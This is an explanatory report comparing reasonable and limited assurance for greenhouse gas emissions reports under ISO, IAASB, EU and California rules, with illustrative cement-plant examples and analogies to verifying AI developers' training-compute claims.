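# Reasonable and limited assurance for emissions reports and AI compute claims

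## What a level of assurance is

Assurance is an independent check on information that one party prepares and another relies on. The best-known example is the audit of a company's accounts. For greenhouse gas emissions, a company calculates what it emitted over a year, and an outside verifier examines the figure and gives a written opinion on it. The check can provide reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires more work and ends in a positive statement that the figure is materially right. With limited assurance, the verifier does less work and gives a negative statement, that it found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong. Some laws now attach duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and anyone who wanted to check a developer's statement of that amount would have to choose between the same two levels.

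Two international bodies publish the main standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 14064-3, whose 2019 text is reproduced unchanged in a draft national standard, the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases*. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants, publishes ISAE 3410 for emissions reports, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012). ISAE 3410 comes under a general standard, ISAE 3000, set out in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). The ISO and IAASB standards overlap enough that New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, lets emissions verifiers use either ISO 14064-3 or the local version of ISAE 3410 for periods beginning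 before 15 December 2026.

For reporting periods that begin on or after that date, the IAASB (2025) is replacing the accountants' standard, ISAE 3410, with a broader one, ISSA 5000, which keeps the two levels of assurance. Where national law requires a local version of ISAE 3410, verifiers may keep using that version, but they can no longer claim to comply with the international standards, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

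### The parties and the figure

An assurance engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties: the organisation responsible for the information, the verifier (accountants say "practitioner") and the users who rely on the result. Suppose a cement maker reports emissions of 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a year. The company measured the fuel, chose the conversion factors and calculated the total, and it remains responsible for the figure after someone else has checked it. The users might be a regulator, a lender or a large customer. ISO calls whoever requests the check the "client", and this may be the cement maker itself. Because a verifier can be working for the company whose figure it is checking, both families of standards require impartiality.

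Whether 100,000 tonnes is right depends on the criteria, which are the rules for what the company had to count. Suppose power stations elsewhere emitted another 15,000 tonnes generating electricity for the cement maker's mills. The report is correct if the criteria cover only the company's own chimneys, but 15,000 tonnes short if they include purchased electricity. Under ISAE 3410, a verifier must confirm that the criteria address at least the organisation's boundary, the gases to count, acceptable calculation methods, and enough disclosure for users to understand the main judgements.

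Both levels of assurance need clear criteria for the quantity being checked. ISAE 3000 states that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and ISO 14064-3 likewise bars verifiers from changing the level to get around gaps in the criteria or the evidence.

A misstatement is an error, omission or misrepresentation in the report, and it is material if it could change a decision of someone relying on the report. A regulator collecting payment by the tonne would care if the cement maker forgot a backup kiln that emitted 8,000 tonnes, but probably no one would care about a forgotten 40 tonnes from a delivery van. Users of the report may specify the threshold for materiality. If they don't, the verifier sets it and informs the client. Because small errors can add up to a material misstatement, verifiers also work to a lower internal threshold, called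 performance materiality.

Materiality depends on qualitative factors as well as numerical ones. ISO 14064-3 gives examples of qualitative problems, such as records that the company struggles to locate and weak controls that reduce the verifier's confidence in the data.

A figure can also go wrong in several distinct ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may be useless against another. Suppose the cement maker burned a trainload of coal in the last week of December but entered it in January. It weighed the coal properly and applied the right conversion factor, and the annual figure is still wrong, because the emissions sit in the wrong period. Verifiers call each way in which a figure must be right an assertion, and correct timing is the assertion of cut-off. ISO 14064-3 has four more for emissions:

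- occurrence: the recorded emissions happened and belong to this organisation
- completeness: nothing that belongs in the record is missing
- accuracy: the measurements and calculations are right
- classification: each emission appears under its proper type

Completeness is harder to check. A verifier who traces entries in the company's ledger back to fuel invoices and meter readings can find entries that are false or badly calculated, but not a kiln that was never entered. To find the kiln, the verifier has to start from the plant and its primary records and work towards the reported total. An organisation that wants to report low emissions has an obvious reason to omit some and little reason to invent any.

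### The two levels

ISO 14064-3 defines a level of assurance as the degree of confidence in the emissions report. For reasonable assurance, the verifier designs the nature and extent of the work to provide "a high but not absolute level of assurance" on historical data, and for limited assurance, to provide a reduced level.

Both definitions concern the design of the work. The verifier and the client therefore agree on the level before the work starts, considering the users' needs, and the verifier cannot change it during the work. If the evidence will not support reasonable assurance, the verifier cannot issue a limited assurance opinion from the same file instead. To change the level, the verifier must document the reasons and begin a new verification.

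The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 defines levels of assurance in terms of engagement risk, which is the risk that the verifier expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement. Reasonable assurance requires the verifier to reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". Limited assurance leaves a greater risk, which must still be acceptable in the circumstances. The work must also be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

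The standard allows limited assurance to fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so limited assurance opinions on two companies can rest on very different amounts of work. In *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012), a summary of the emissions standard, IAASB staff likewise warned that the level of assurance obtained could vary significantly with the procedures performed. The successor standard, as set out in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), does not narrow this range, though it describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, while ISAE 3410 said only "lower".

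Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because verifiers examine samples, the company's own safeguards have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. The IAASB judges that eliminating the risk of a wrong conclusion is very rarely possible or worth the cost, which is why the assurance is called "reasonable".

Verifiers sell two other services that a reader could mistake for a level of assurance. One is agreed-upon procedures, in which the users settle on a list of checks and the verifier carries them out and reports the results without giving an opinion. A regulator might ask a verifier to compare the cement maker's twelve monthly gas bills with its ledger. The verifier would report that eleven matched and one did not. The regulator would still have to judge whether 100,000 tonnes is a fair total.

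An engagement to carry out agreed checks can be more extensive than a verification. The two differ in who is responsible for whether the checks are enough. For agreed checks, ISO 14064-3 gives that responsibility to the users. In an assurance engagement it falls to the verifier, who may have to add checks when something unexpected turns up. Even a thorough list of agreed checks can leave a gap that no one has undertaken to look for.

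Validation applies to claims about the future. If the cement maker forecasts that a new kiln will cut its emissions by 30% over five years, a validator can only evaluate whether the assumptions and methods behind the forecast are reasonable, because there is no historical figure to verify. The opinion has to warn that actual results may differ. ISO limits levels of assurance to historical information, so a validated forecast carries neither reasonable nor limited assurance.

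### The risk of a wrong clean opinion

A clean opinion is one in which the verifier reports no material problem. For it to be wrong, three things have to happen. A material misstatement must arise, the organisation's own safeguards must fail to stop it, and the verifier must then miss it. The standards call the chances of these events inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Auditors commonly multiply them:

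risk of a wrong clean opinion = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Verifiers control only detection risk. They can assess the other two risks but cannot directly change them, so in practice they set a target for the overall risk and use the formula to calculate how much detection risk that target allows.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cement maker's data are messy enough to produce a material error with probability 0.6, and that its internal checks would miss such an error half the time. The chance that the report is materially wrong before verification is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the verifier wants the risk of a wrong clean opinion to be 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17, so the verifier must catch five out of six material errors that reach the report. With a target of 20%, detection risk can be as high as 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, and catching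 one out of three is enough.

The answer depends on how good the company's controls are. The table keeps inherent risk at 0.6 and varies control risk, again with invented numbers.

| Control risk | Chance of a material error before verification | Detection risk allowed by a 5% target | Detection risk allowed by a 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (good controls) | 0.12 | 0.42 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
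| 1.0 (no working controls) | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The standards require the verifier to do some work even when the formula does not. With good controls, the 20% target is met before the verifier starts, so the formula, taken literally, would permit an opinion with no work behind it. Under ISAE 3000, the verifier must perform enough procedures to reach a meaningful level of assurance, even after finding no area where a material misstatement is likely.

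There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the arithmetic. ISO 14064-3 and ISAE 3410 attach no percentage to either level, so the 5% and 20% are only illustrations. ISAE 3000 lists the three components without multiplying them, describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and leaves the weighing of risks to professional judgement. Multiplying the components is also valid only if detection risk means the chance of missing the errors that got past the company's controls, which may be harder to find than errors in general. For example, an employee who hides a kiln from the company's reviewers will presumably try to hide it from the verifier too.

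ISO 14064-3 attributes the higher risk of limited assurance to only one term in the formula, detection risk. The company and its data are the same at either level, but the verifier looks in less detail. Limited assurance also relies more on the company. ISO allows the verifier to do less at this level because it assumes the company's controls are reliable, and testing them is optional. According to the same guidance, a verifier typically accepts a limited engagement only after completing one at the reasonable level for the same organisation, and so already knows something about those controls.

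If the cement maker's verifier assumes a control risk of 0.5 but the controls do not work at all, the remaining risk is twice what the verifier planned for. It is 10% instead of 5% for reasonable assurance, and 40% instead of 20% for limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the verifier must examine how the controls are designed and whether the company has put them into operation, and so has a fair chance of noticing the mistake and adding checks. For limited assurance, the verifier may have little evidence beyond the answers of the company's own staff.

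Limited assurance is a weaker check than reasonable assurance against the same tolerance for error. ISO 14064-3 applies materiality in the same way at both levels, and ISAE 3410's requirement to determine materiality does not distinguish between them. If 5,000 tonnes is material for the cement maker's report, it is material for either verifier. In the invented example, an error of that size in the report has a one-in-six chance of remaining after the deeper check and a two-in-three chance of remaining after the lighter one. A user who can accept larger errors should ask for a higher materiality threshold, which is a separate request from the level of assurance.

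### From tonnes to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute claim is a developer's statement of this total for a given model. The developer may state only that the total is below a legal limit.

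A claim just below such a limit resembles an emissions figure in a trading scheme. A company in a trading scheme must give up an allowance for each tonne it reports, so it saves the price of an allowance for every tonne it leaves out. In 2012, IAASB staff put the worldwide value of the main schemes at more than $140 billion. A developer also gains from a low count, because it escapes the duties that start at the limit. Completeness is the main assertion to worry about in both cases, because whoever does the counting profits from omissions.

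An emitter saves more with each tonne it leaves out of its report, while a developer saves only if leaving out computation keeps its reported total under the limit. With a hypothetical limit of 100 units, a developer that claims 96 is wrong about its legal position if the true total is a little over 4% higher, whereas one that claims 20 is wrong only if it left out four-fifths of its computation. A 5% error could therefore be material to a regulator reading the first claim and irrelevant to one reading the second, even though the two developers may have counted with equal care.

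A developer who states before training that a model will stay under the limit is making a forecast, for which a verifier could offer at most validation on ISO's terms. A verifier can give reasonable or limited assurance only once there is a record of the computation performed.

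## Which level emissions rules require, and why

### Emissions trading

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) covers power stations, factories and airlines. Each operator must report its emissions once a year and have an accredited verifier check the report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which governs these checks, requires the verifier to aim for a report that "concludes with reasonable assurance" that the operator's figures are free from material misstatement, and has no provision for limited assurance.

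The reported total determines how many allowances the operator owes. An allowance is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, and after each year the operator must surrender one allowance for every tonne in its verified report. Suppose the cement maker emitted 100,000 tonnes and holds 80,000 allowances. It must buy 20,000 more, which at an invented price of €70 each costs €1.4 million. If its report leaves out 8,000 tonnes from the backup kiln, it buys only 12,000 and saves €560,000. A company that received all its allowances free would gain just as much from the same omission, because it could sell the 8,000 it did not have to surrender.

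Leaving emissions out of a report also undermines the EU's limit on total emissions, which it enforces by limiting the number of allowances. Any unreported tonne is emitted outside that limit.

If the evidence falls short, the verifier cannot offer a weaker opinion instead. The regulation allows four conclusions:

- the report is satisfactory
- it contains material misstatements that the operator has not corrected
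- the verifier could not get enough evidence, for example because data are missing
- the operator's departures from its permit or approved monitoring plan leave too little clarity for reasonable assurance

A cement maker that has lost three months of fuel records may therefore not get a clean opinion of any kind. It must still send the verifier's report to the authority, whatever the conclusion.

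The rules require the same level of assurance for emitters of all sizes, but they tolerate a smaller percentage error from the largest. Materiality is 5% of reported emissions for small and medium-sized installations and 2% for the largest. For the cement maker, 5% is 5,000 tonnes, or €350,000 at the invented price. Airlines move from 5% to 2% when they pass 500,000 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year. An airline reporting 500,000 tonnes can therefore be wrong by 25,000 tonnes before the error is material on size alone, while one reporting 510,000 tonnes can be wrong by only 10,200. The verifier may still treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or how it came about.

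Some of the rules target errors that would benefit the operator financially. When an operator fills a gap in its emissions data and cannot get a method approved in time, the verifier must check in particular that the estimate does not understate emissions. Some operators also receive free allowances based on how much they produce, so they gain from reporting high production. For gaps in production data, the verifier must check that the estimate is neither too low nor too high. Production reports also need reasonable assurance, so the level is the same whether the operator would profit from a low figure or a high one.

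The EU applies the same level to imports. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers of goods such as cement, steel, aluminium and fertiliser for the emissions released in making them. For goods imported from 2026 onward, importers can use either official default values or the foreign plant's actual emissions, but a verifier must have checked the actual emissions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) requires reasonable assurance for that check.

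Under the border levy, the plant reports its emissions and the importer pays, but the plant still has a reason to understate them because a lower figure makes its cement cheaper to import. The Commission modelled the border rules on the EU ETS for consistency, rather than working out the assurance level separately. It also lets verifiers accredited for the EU ETS apply to extend their accreditation to the levy.

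### Voluntary reporting and the accountants' standard

Many companies publish emissions figures without having to pay for each tonne they emit. Under ISO 14064-3, the verifier and the client choose the level of assurance where no law sets it. The client is often the company that produced the figure, and it usually pays for the work, so it has an interest in choosing limited assurance, which is cheaper. An investor or customer who would prefer reasonable assurance may have no part in the decision.

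ISO's ban on changing the level of assurance midway prevents one abuse of this freedom. Without the ban, readers could not distinguish a company that switched to limited assurance because its records were poor from one with good records that chose limited assurance from the start.

ISAE 3410, the accountants' standard for emissions reports, was first drafted to cover only reasonable assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements Basis for Conclusions* (2012) describes how the board added limited assurance. The board began the project in 2007 and published a working draft in October 2009. Many of the 35 submissions it received pointed out that the draft left out limited assurance and that verifiers urgently needed a standard for both levels. Companies were already publishing limited assurance reports on their emissions. The board included limited assurance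 in its next draft, in December 2010, and approved the final standard in March 2012.

In the second consultation, respondents disagreed over how much limited assurance should require. A few wanted the verifier to study every component of the company's internal controls, as reasonable assurance requires. The board refused because it thought this was unnecessary and would add significant costs. Most respondents had backed the lighter requirement.

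Others objected that if verifiers could choose their own checks, the assurance they obtained would vary between engagements. The board decided against prescribing the main types of check because the work varied so much. One verifier might be examining the electricity use of a single office, and another complicated chemical processes in several plants. Limited assurance has the wide range described in the previous section partly because one standard covers both kinds of work.

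The IAASB approved the withdrawal of ISAE 3410 in March 2025. Its replacement, ISSA 5000, applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to a calendar-year company's report for 2027.

The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) describes separate requirements for limited and reasonable assurance, set side by side as in ISAE 3410. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), ISSA 5000, the new standard, incorporates elements of both ISAE 3410 and the general standard, ISAE 3000. It covers all kinds of sustainability information, so a verifier can apply it to emissions and other topics, such as injury rates, in the same report.

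### Corporate reporting laws in the EU and California

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to publish sustainability reports, which normally include emissions, and to obtain limited assurance on them. Lawmakers originally left open a later move to reasonable assurance. The European Commission then proposed removing that option in Omnibus I, a package of cuts to reporting duties, as the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator, explains in *Omnibus package*.

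The final law, Directive (EU) 2026/470, follows the proposal. Assurance remains compulsory but will stay at the limited level, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published*. The directive came into force on 18 March 2026. EU countries have until 19 March 2027 to write this change into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

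The EU requires assurance but does not yet have its own standard for it. The first group of companies reported in 2025 on their 2024 data, but the deadline for adopting a limited assurance standard is 1 July 2027 (Accountancy Europe, *Omnibus explained*, 2026).

California still plans to move up to reasonable assurance. Its law SB 253 applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The law divides emissions into three scopes. For the cement maker, Scope 1 is the emissions from its own chimneys and vehicles, and Scope 2 is the 15,000 tonnes that power stations emitted to supply its electricity. Scope 3 is all other emissions up and down the supply chain, such as those from the lorries that a customer hires to collect the cement.

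The state's regulation implementing the law took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). On 9 November, a federal appeals court declined to block the Scope 1 and 2 requirements but held that the Scope 3 requirements probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were still due the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Scope 3 reporting was to begin in 2027, but Morrison Foerster expects it to remain paused for the foreseeable future, in *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

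Those first reports needed no assurance. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers the law, waived it for 2026, according to Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261*, written when the deadline was still in August. CARB kept the waiver after moving the deadline to November, according to ALL4's *California SB 253 July 2026 Rulemaking Updates and Public Workshop*. Companies that had not been collecting emissions data before 5 December 2024 could send a letter explaining this instead of a report.

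Miller Nash's *More Time Now, More Work Later* describes preliminary CARB proposals that include limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions for reports from 2027. APA Engineering, a firm that summarises the rules for companies, says reasonable assurance is to follow by 2030.

### How common each level is

In practice, most corporate assurance is limited. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two partner organisations run the largest regular survey. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (IFAC, 2026) describes the latest edition, which covers about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions and uses 2024 data. Of the companies that reported sustainability information, 75% obtained assurance on at least some of it. According to *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026), 83% of the engagements were limited, so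 at most 17% provided reasonable assurance. In the United States, where the survey covered the 100 largest companies, 99% of the assurance reports were limited.

These percentages cover all sustainability information, so the share for emissions alone could differ, although emissions are the figure that companies most often have checked. An earlier survey of countries outside the G20, IFAC's *State of Play* (2024), found that 97% of companies had their emissions figures assured in 2022, presumably counting only companies that obtained some assurance. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, looked at S&P 500 companies that obtained assurance from a public company audit firm. Most had their emissions assured, and most engagements provided limited assurance.

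The share of assurance that was limited stayed between 80% and 83% in each year from 2019 to 2021, according to IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023). The proportion of reporting companies that obtained any assurance rose from 51% in 2019 to 75% in 2024. Companies new to assurance seem to have bought much the same mix of limited and reasonable assurance as those already using it.

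### Whether the level follows the consequences of error

One explanation is that rule-makers ask for reasonable assurance when an error would have serious consequences. An error could matter more if payments depend on the number of tonnes reported, if the law requires the report, or if the company gains from getting the figure wrong.

| Regime | Level | Money tied to each unit reported | Legal duty | Direction of error that benefits the company |
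|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS, emissions | Reasonable | Yes | Yes | Too low |
| EU ETS, production data for free allowances | Reasonable | Yes | Yes | Too high |
| EU carbon border levy | Reasonable | Yes, paid by the importer | Yes, if the importer uses actual emissions | Too low |
| EU corporate reporting | Limited | No | Yes | Too low |
| California SB 253 | None for 2026, limited proposed from 2027, reasonable planned by 2030 | No | Yes | Too low |
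| Voluntary reporting | Mostly limited | No | No | Too low |

The explanation that best fits the current rules is that the required level depends on whether money is at stake for each tonne. A legal duty to report does not decide the level, since large companies in the EU must report by law and still need only limited assurance. Nor does an incentive to understate emissions, since nearly every company would like to look cleaner than it is, although the incentive is much stronger when each missing tonne saves €70.

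The cement maker may have to report the same emissions twice, with different levels of assurance. Its EU ETS report needs reasonable assurance. If the company is large enough to fall under the CSRD, it must also include those emissions in a corporate report that needs only limited assurance. The kilns, fuel meters and chemistry are the same for both reports, but only the EU ETS report determines how many allowances the company gives up.

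Lawmakers might have chosen limited assurance partly because corporate reports also contain figures that are much harder to check, such as emissions from suppliers. That cannot be the whole reason, because California's proposal for 2027 applies limited assurance only to Scope 1 and 2, and Scope 1 consists of the same sort of direct emissions that verifiers check to the higher level in the EU ETS.

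Some evidence also suggests that less depends on the corporate figures. Morrison reports that in the United States in 2024, assured sustainability information came out an average of 124 days after the company's financial audit report, so few investors are probably waiting for it before deciding what to do with their shares.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the table suggests. All three regimes that require reasonable assurance belong to the EU, and the Commission deliberately copied the border levy's rules from the EU ETS, so the three are closer to a single decision than to three independent ones.

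Several cases also don't fit the idea that the consequences of error determine the level required. California plans to require reasonable assurance by 2030, although no company will pay by the tonne under SB 253, and until this year the EU kept open the option of requiring it too. California seems to be allowing for inexperience by giving companies a year to start reporting and a few years of lighter checks before the full requirement. If so, the level depends partly on how ready companies and verifiers are, and the consequences of error determine only the final level.

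A small installation in the EU ETS needs the same level of assurance as a power station emitting millions of tonnes, even though much less money is at stake. For a plant that emits 10,000 tonnes a year, the 5% materiality level is 500 tonnes, worth €35,000 at the invented price of €70 a tonne. Yet a multinational whose investors have billions at stake can publish its total with limited assurance. The EU makes it easier for verifiers to skip site visits to small emitters, but it doesn't lower the level of assurance required.

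Consequences do not easily explain the survey figures either. US companies do not obviously face milder consequences for a wrong emissions figure than companies elsewhere, yet their assurance is almost never reasonable. The type of verifier may matter, but accounting firms' habit of giving limited assurance cannot explain the US figure of 99%. IFAC's data for 2019 to 2021 show that 97% of accounting firms' engagements were limited, while other providers, at least in the Asia-Pacific region, gave reasonable assurance more often. But audit firms issued only 32% of US assurance reports in 2024. National custom and price probably explain much of what companies buy when the law lets them choose.

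Emissions rules therefore give a fairly clear precedent for figures that determine a per-unit payment, but a much weaker one for figures that carry only a legal duty. A developer's claim to be under a compute threshold is the second kind, because the developer owes nothing for each additional operation. For such figures, the EU has settled on limited assurance, while California plans to require reasonable assurance.

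## What the verifier does at each level

Verifiers use the same methods at both levels of assurance. They question the company's staff, inspect documents and equipment, watch people at work, ask outsiders to confirm facts, redo calculations and compare figures. The standards leave much of the choice of methods to the verifier. The levels differ in which checks the verifier must carry out, how exact those checks must be, and how often the verifier can accept what the company says without checking it.

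Most of the differences concern these kinds of check:

- An analytical procedure compares the reported figure with what related data would lead one to expect, for example this year's emissions with this year's output of cement.
- A test of details checks individual entries against their sources, for example a ledger entry for coal against the supplier's invoice.
- A test of controls checks that one of the company's own safeguards against error worked during the year.

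ISAE 3410 uses two columns for requirements that differ between limited and reasonable assurance. All other requirements apply at both levels. The table below follows the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants. The Australian version, *ASAE 3410 Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (AUASB, 2025), has the same layout.

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
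|---|---|---|
| Understanding controls | Ask staff about some parts of the control system | Cover all parts, evaluate the design of controls and confirm that they are in place |
| Assessing risk | For the whole report and each material type of emission | Also for each assertion within a type |
| Tests of controls | Not required | Required when the verifier relies on controls, or when other checks cannot give enough evidence |
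| Minimum check on each material type of emission | None specified | A test of details or an analytical procedure, however low the risk |
| Precision of the expected figure | None specified | Precise enough to reveal a material misstatement |
| Unexplained difference | Ask the company, then consider whether to do more | Ask, obtain evidence for the answer and do other checks as needed |
| Estimates | Judge the method and whether the company applies it consistently | Also test the estimate, test the controls over it or make an independent one |
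| Late adjustments | Ask about material ones | Examine material ones |
| Site work | Usually fewer sites | Often every significant site |
| New signs of error | Add checks if the report may be materially wrong | Revise the risk assessment and the plan whenever new evidence contradicts them |

### Learning how the company works

At either level, the verifier starts by finding out what the company does, where its emissions come from, how it measures them and what has changed since last year. The verifier must ask managers whether they know of any fraud that affects the report, and must judge whether the company's methods suit its operations and fit the criteria.

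The first difference concerns the company's controls. Suppose an engineer at the cement maker compares each month's gas meter reading with the supplier's invoice and signs a form. For limited assurance, the verifier has to ask about management's general approach to controls, the system that produces the emissions data, and the results of the company's own risk assessment. The engineer's monthly comparison is a specific control, so the verifier does not have to ask about it, although according to the guidance in ISAE 3410 it may often be appropriate to ask about such controls.

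For reasonable assurance, the verifier must understand the specific controls that are relevant to the main risks. It has to judge whether the monthly comparison would catch a faulty meter, and confirm that the company makes the comparison. Asking the engineer is not enough, so the verifier might look at a signed form and the invoice that goes with it.

Even then, the verifier knows only that the control exists and makes sense. The engineer may have signed the forms for January and February and then gone on leave until the autumn. To find out whether the control worked all year, the verifier needs a test of controls, such as picking forms from different months and repeating the comparison.

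### Deciding where to look

The verifier next works out where a material misstatement could be. For limited assurance, it can treat all the cement maker's coal emissions as one risk. For reasonable assurance, it must consider each assertion separately: whether the company weighed the coal correctly, left out any deliveries, or entered some in the wrong year.

A limited assurance verifier who considers coal risky might check the weights of a few deliveries and miss a December trainload that the company recorded in January. A reasonable assurance verifier has to consider timing as a separate risk, and can then check deliveries around the end of the year.

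At both levels, the verifier must consider how likely it is that the company misstated its emissions on purpose or left out a significant source. The guidance in ISAE 3410 notes that companies more easily overlook less obvious sources, such as leaks. Fraud is a greater concern when the people who prepare the figures earn much of their pay by meeting ambitious emissions targets.

The verifier then draws up a plan for gathering evidence. ISO 14064-3 advises against showing this plan to the client or the company, presumably because staff who knew which records the verifier would examine could tidy up only those records.

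### Collecting evidence

For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3410 requires at least one test of details or analytical procedure for every material type of emission, even if the verifier thinks an error is unlikely. ISO 14064-3, in the text issued by the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, requires both analytical procedures and tests for each material type.

Neither minimum applies to limited assurance. Under ISO 14064-3, the verifier must still address every item in the report but can concentrate on areas where material misstatements are likely. Most of the evidence comes from questions and analytical procedures.

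ISAE 3410 illustrates the difference with a plant that burns coal. The plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend partly on the coal's carbon content, which a laboratory measures. For limited assurance, the verifier may decide that reading the company's laboratory results is enough. For reasonable assurance, the verifier may decide to take samples and have them analysed independently. Only the independent analysis can show that the company sent unrepresentative samples to its laboratory.

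Under ISAE 3410, a reasonable assurance verifier has to test a control only if it wants to rely on that control and do fewer checks of other kinds, or if other checks alone cannot provide enough evidence. Other checks may not be enough when records exist only in electronic form, as with equipment that measures emissions continuously, because someone could alter an entry without leaving a trace if the system's safeguards fail. Even a limited assurance verifier may need to test controls in that situation. The same applies to an AI developer whose only record of training compute is an electronic log.

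When the verifier uses analytical procedures for reasonable assurance, it needs an expected figure precise enough to identify a material misstatement. If 5,000 tonnes is material for the cement maker, an expected figure accurate to within 2,000 tonnes can reveal a misstatement of 5,000 tonnes, but one accurate only to within 10,000 tonnes probably cannot. For limited assurance, it may be enough to predict whether emissions should have gone up or down. The verifier may also use regional totals instead of figures for each plant, or data whose reliability it has tested less thoroughly.

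A precise expectation can take little work to form. Burning a known quantity of gas of known composition gives off a fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a verifier with good fuel data can predict emissions closely at either level. Other operations don't allow such a simple calculation. ISAE 3410 mentions cobalt nickel plants, where emissions may have little relation to anything else the company measures.

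The levels also differ in how the verifier follows up an odd result from the comparison. Suppose emissions per tonne of cement fell by 9% and a manager attributes the fall to a new burner. A limited assurance verifier may accept this if it fits what they already know about the plant, but they must consider whether the answer calls for more work. For reasonable assurance, the verifier has to obtain evidence for the explanation, such as the burner's installation date and the fuel use before and after.

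Sample sizes also tend to be larger for reasonable assurance. Suppose one in twenty of the cement maker's many fuel entries is wrong. A random sample of 15 entries has a 46% chance of containing none of the errors (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46), while a sample of 60 has a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). These sample sizes are illustrations, since the standards don't set any. Finding one wrong entry doesn't show how large the total error is, but it gives the verifier a reason to look for more errors.

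### Estimates, late changes and site visits

Some figures in an emissions report are estimates. The cement maker calculates how much coal it burned by adding its purchases to its January stock and subtracting its December stock. Nobody weighs the pile in the yard, so the company estimates its size. If it overestimates the December pile, it reports too little coal burned and too little carbon dioxide.

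For limited assurance, the verifier judges whether the company's way of estimating the pile is appropriate and consistent with last year's. It must then consider whether to do anything else. For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3410 also requires at least one further step:

- test how the company made the estimate and the data behind it
- test the controls over the estimate, along with other suitable checks
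- make an independent estimate and compare the two

ISO 14064-3 gives the verifier less choice at reasonable assurance than at limited assurance. If an estimate materially affects the report, the verifier must test the controls over it and also make its own estimate. For the coal pile, the verifier could make that estimate by surveying the yard.

Companies often adjust their figures while preparing a report. Suppose the cement maker removes 3,000 tonnes at the last minute, saying that someone entered an invoice twice. At both levels, the verifier must reconcile the report with the underlying records. A limited assurance verifier asks about any material adjustment and considers whether the answer is enough. A reasonable assurance verifier examines the adjustment, in this case by finding the two entries and checking that they refer to the same delivery.

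Neither level requires the verifier to visit every site. Under ISAE 3410, the verifier decides whether it needs to visit significant facilities, and the guidance expects more visits for reasonable assurance. For a company with several large plants that burn fuel, a limited assurance verifier may still have to visit some of them to reach a meaningful level of assurance. If a visit is not practical, the verifier can review diagrams of energy and material flows, send the plant's managers a questionnaire or look at satellite images.

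ISO 14064-3 lists cases in which a verifier giving reasonable assurance should visit a site, including the first time it checks the company and after any unexplained material change in emissions. The verifier can skip the visit only if it records a justification. For limited assurance, ISO requires only a visit to the place where the company compiles its total, unless the verifier already knows how the company does this.

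ISO also requires less during the site visit for limited assurance. At the reasonable level, the verifier's list of things to assess includes data systems, controls, measuring devices and the records that link those devices to their calibration (a check against a known standard). The list for limited assurance covers operations, material flows, boundaries and calculations, but omits measuring devices. A verifier working at the limited level could therefore tour a plant without examining its gas meter.

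### Following up a warning sign

If something leads a limited assurance verifier to believe that the report may be materially wrong, ISAE 3410 requires extra checks. The verifier must continue them until it can conclude either that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. The more likely the misstatement seems, the more persuasive the evidence has to be.

Suppose the verifier visits the cement maker and sees a chimney that doesn't match anything in the report. It belongs to the backup kiln, which could have emitted 8,000 tonnes. The verifier asks whether the kiln's emissions are in the total under another heading, and the manager says they are included in the coal figure. The possible omission is too large for the verifier to rely on that answer alone. The verifier could trace the kiln's fuel records to the ledger.

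If the kiln's fuel records no longer exist, the verifier may be unable to settle the question. The company is not then entitled to a clean opinion just because it ordered limited assurance. ISAE 3410 treats the missing evidence as a limitation on the scope of the work at both levels of assurance.

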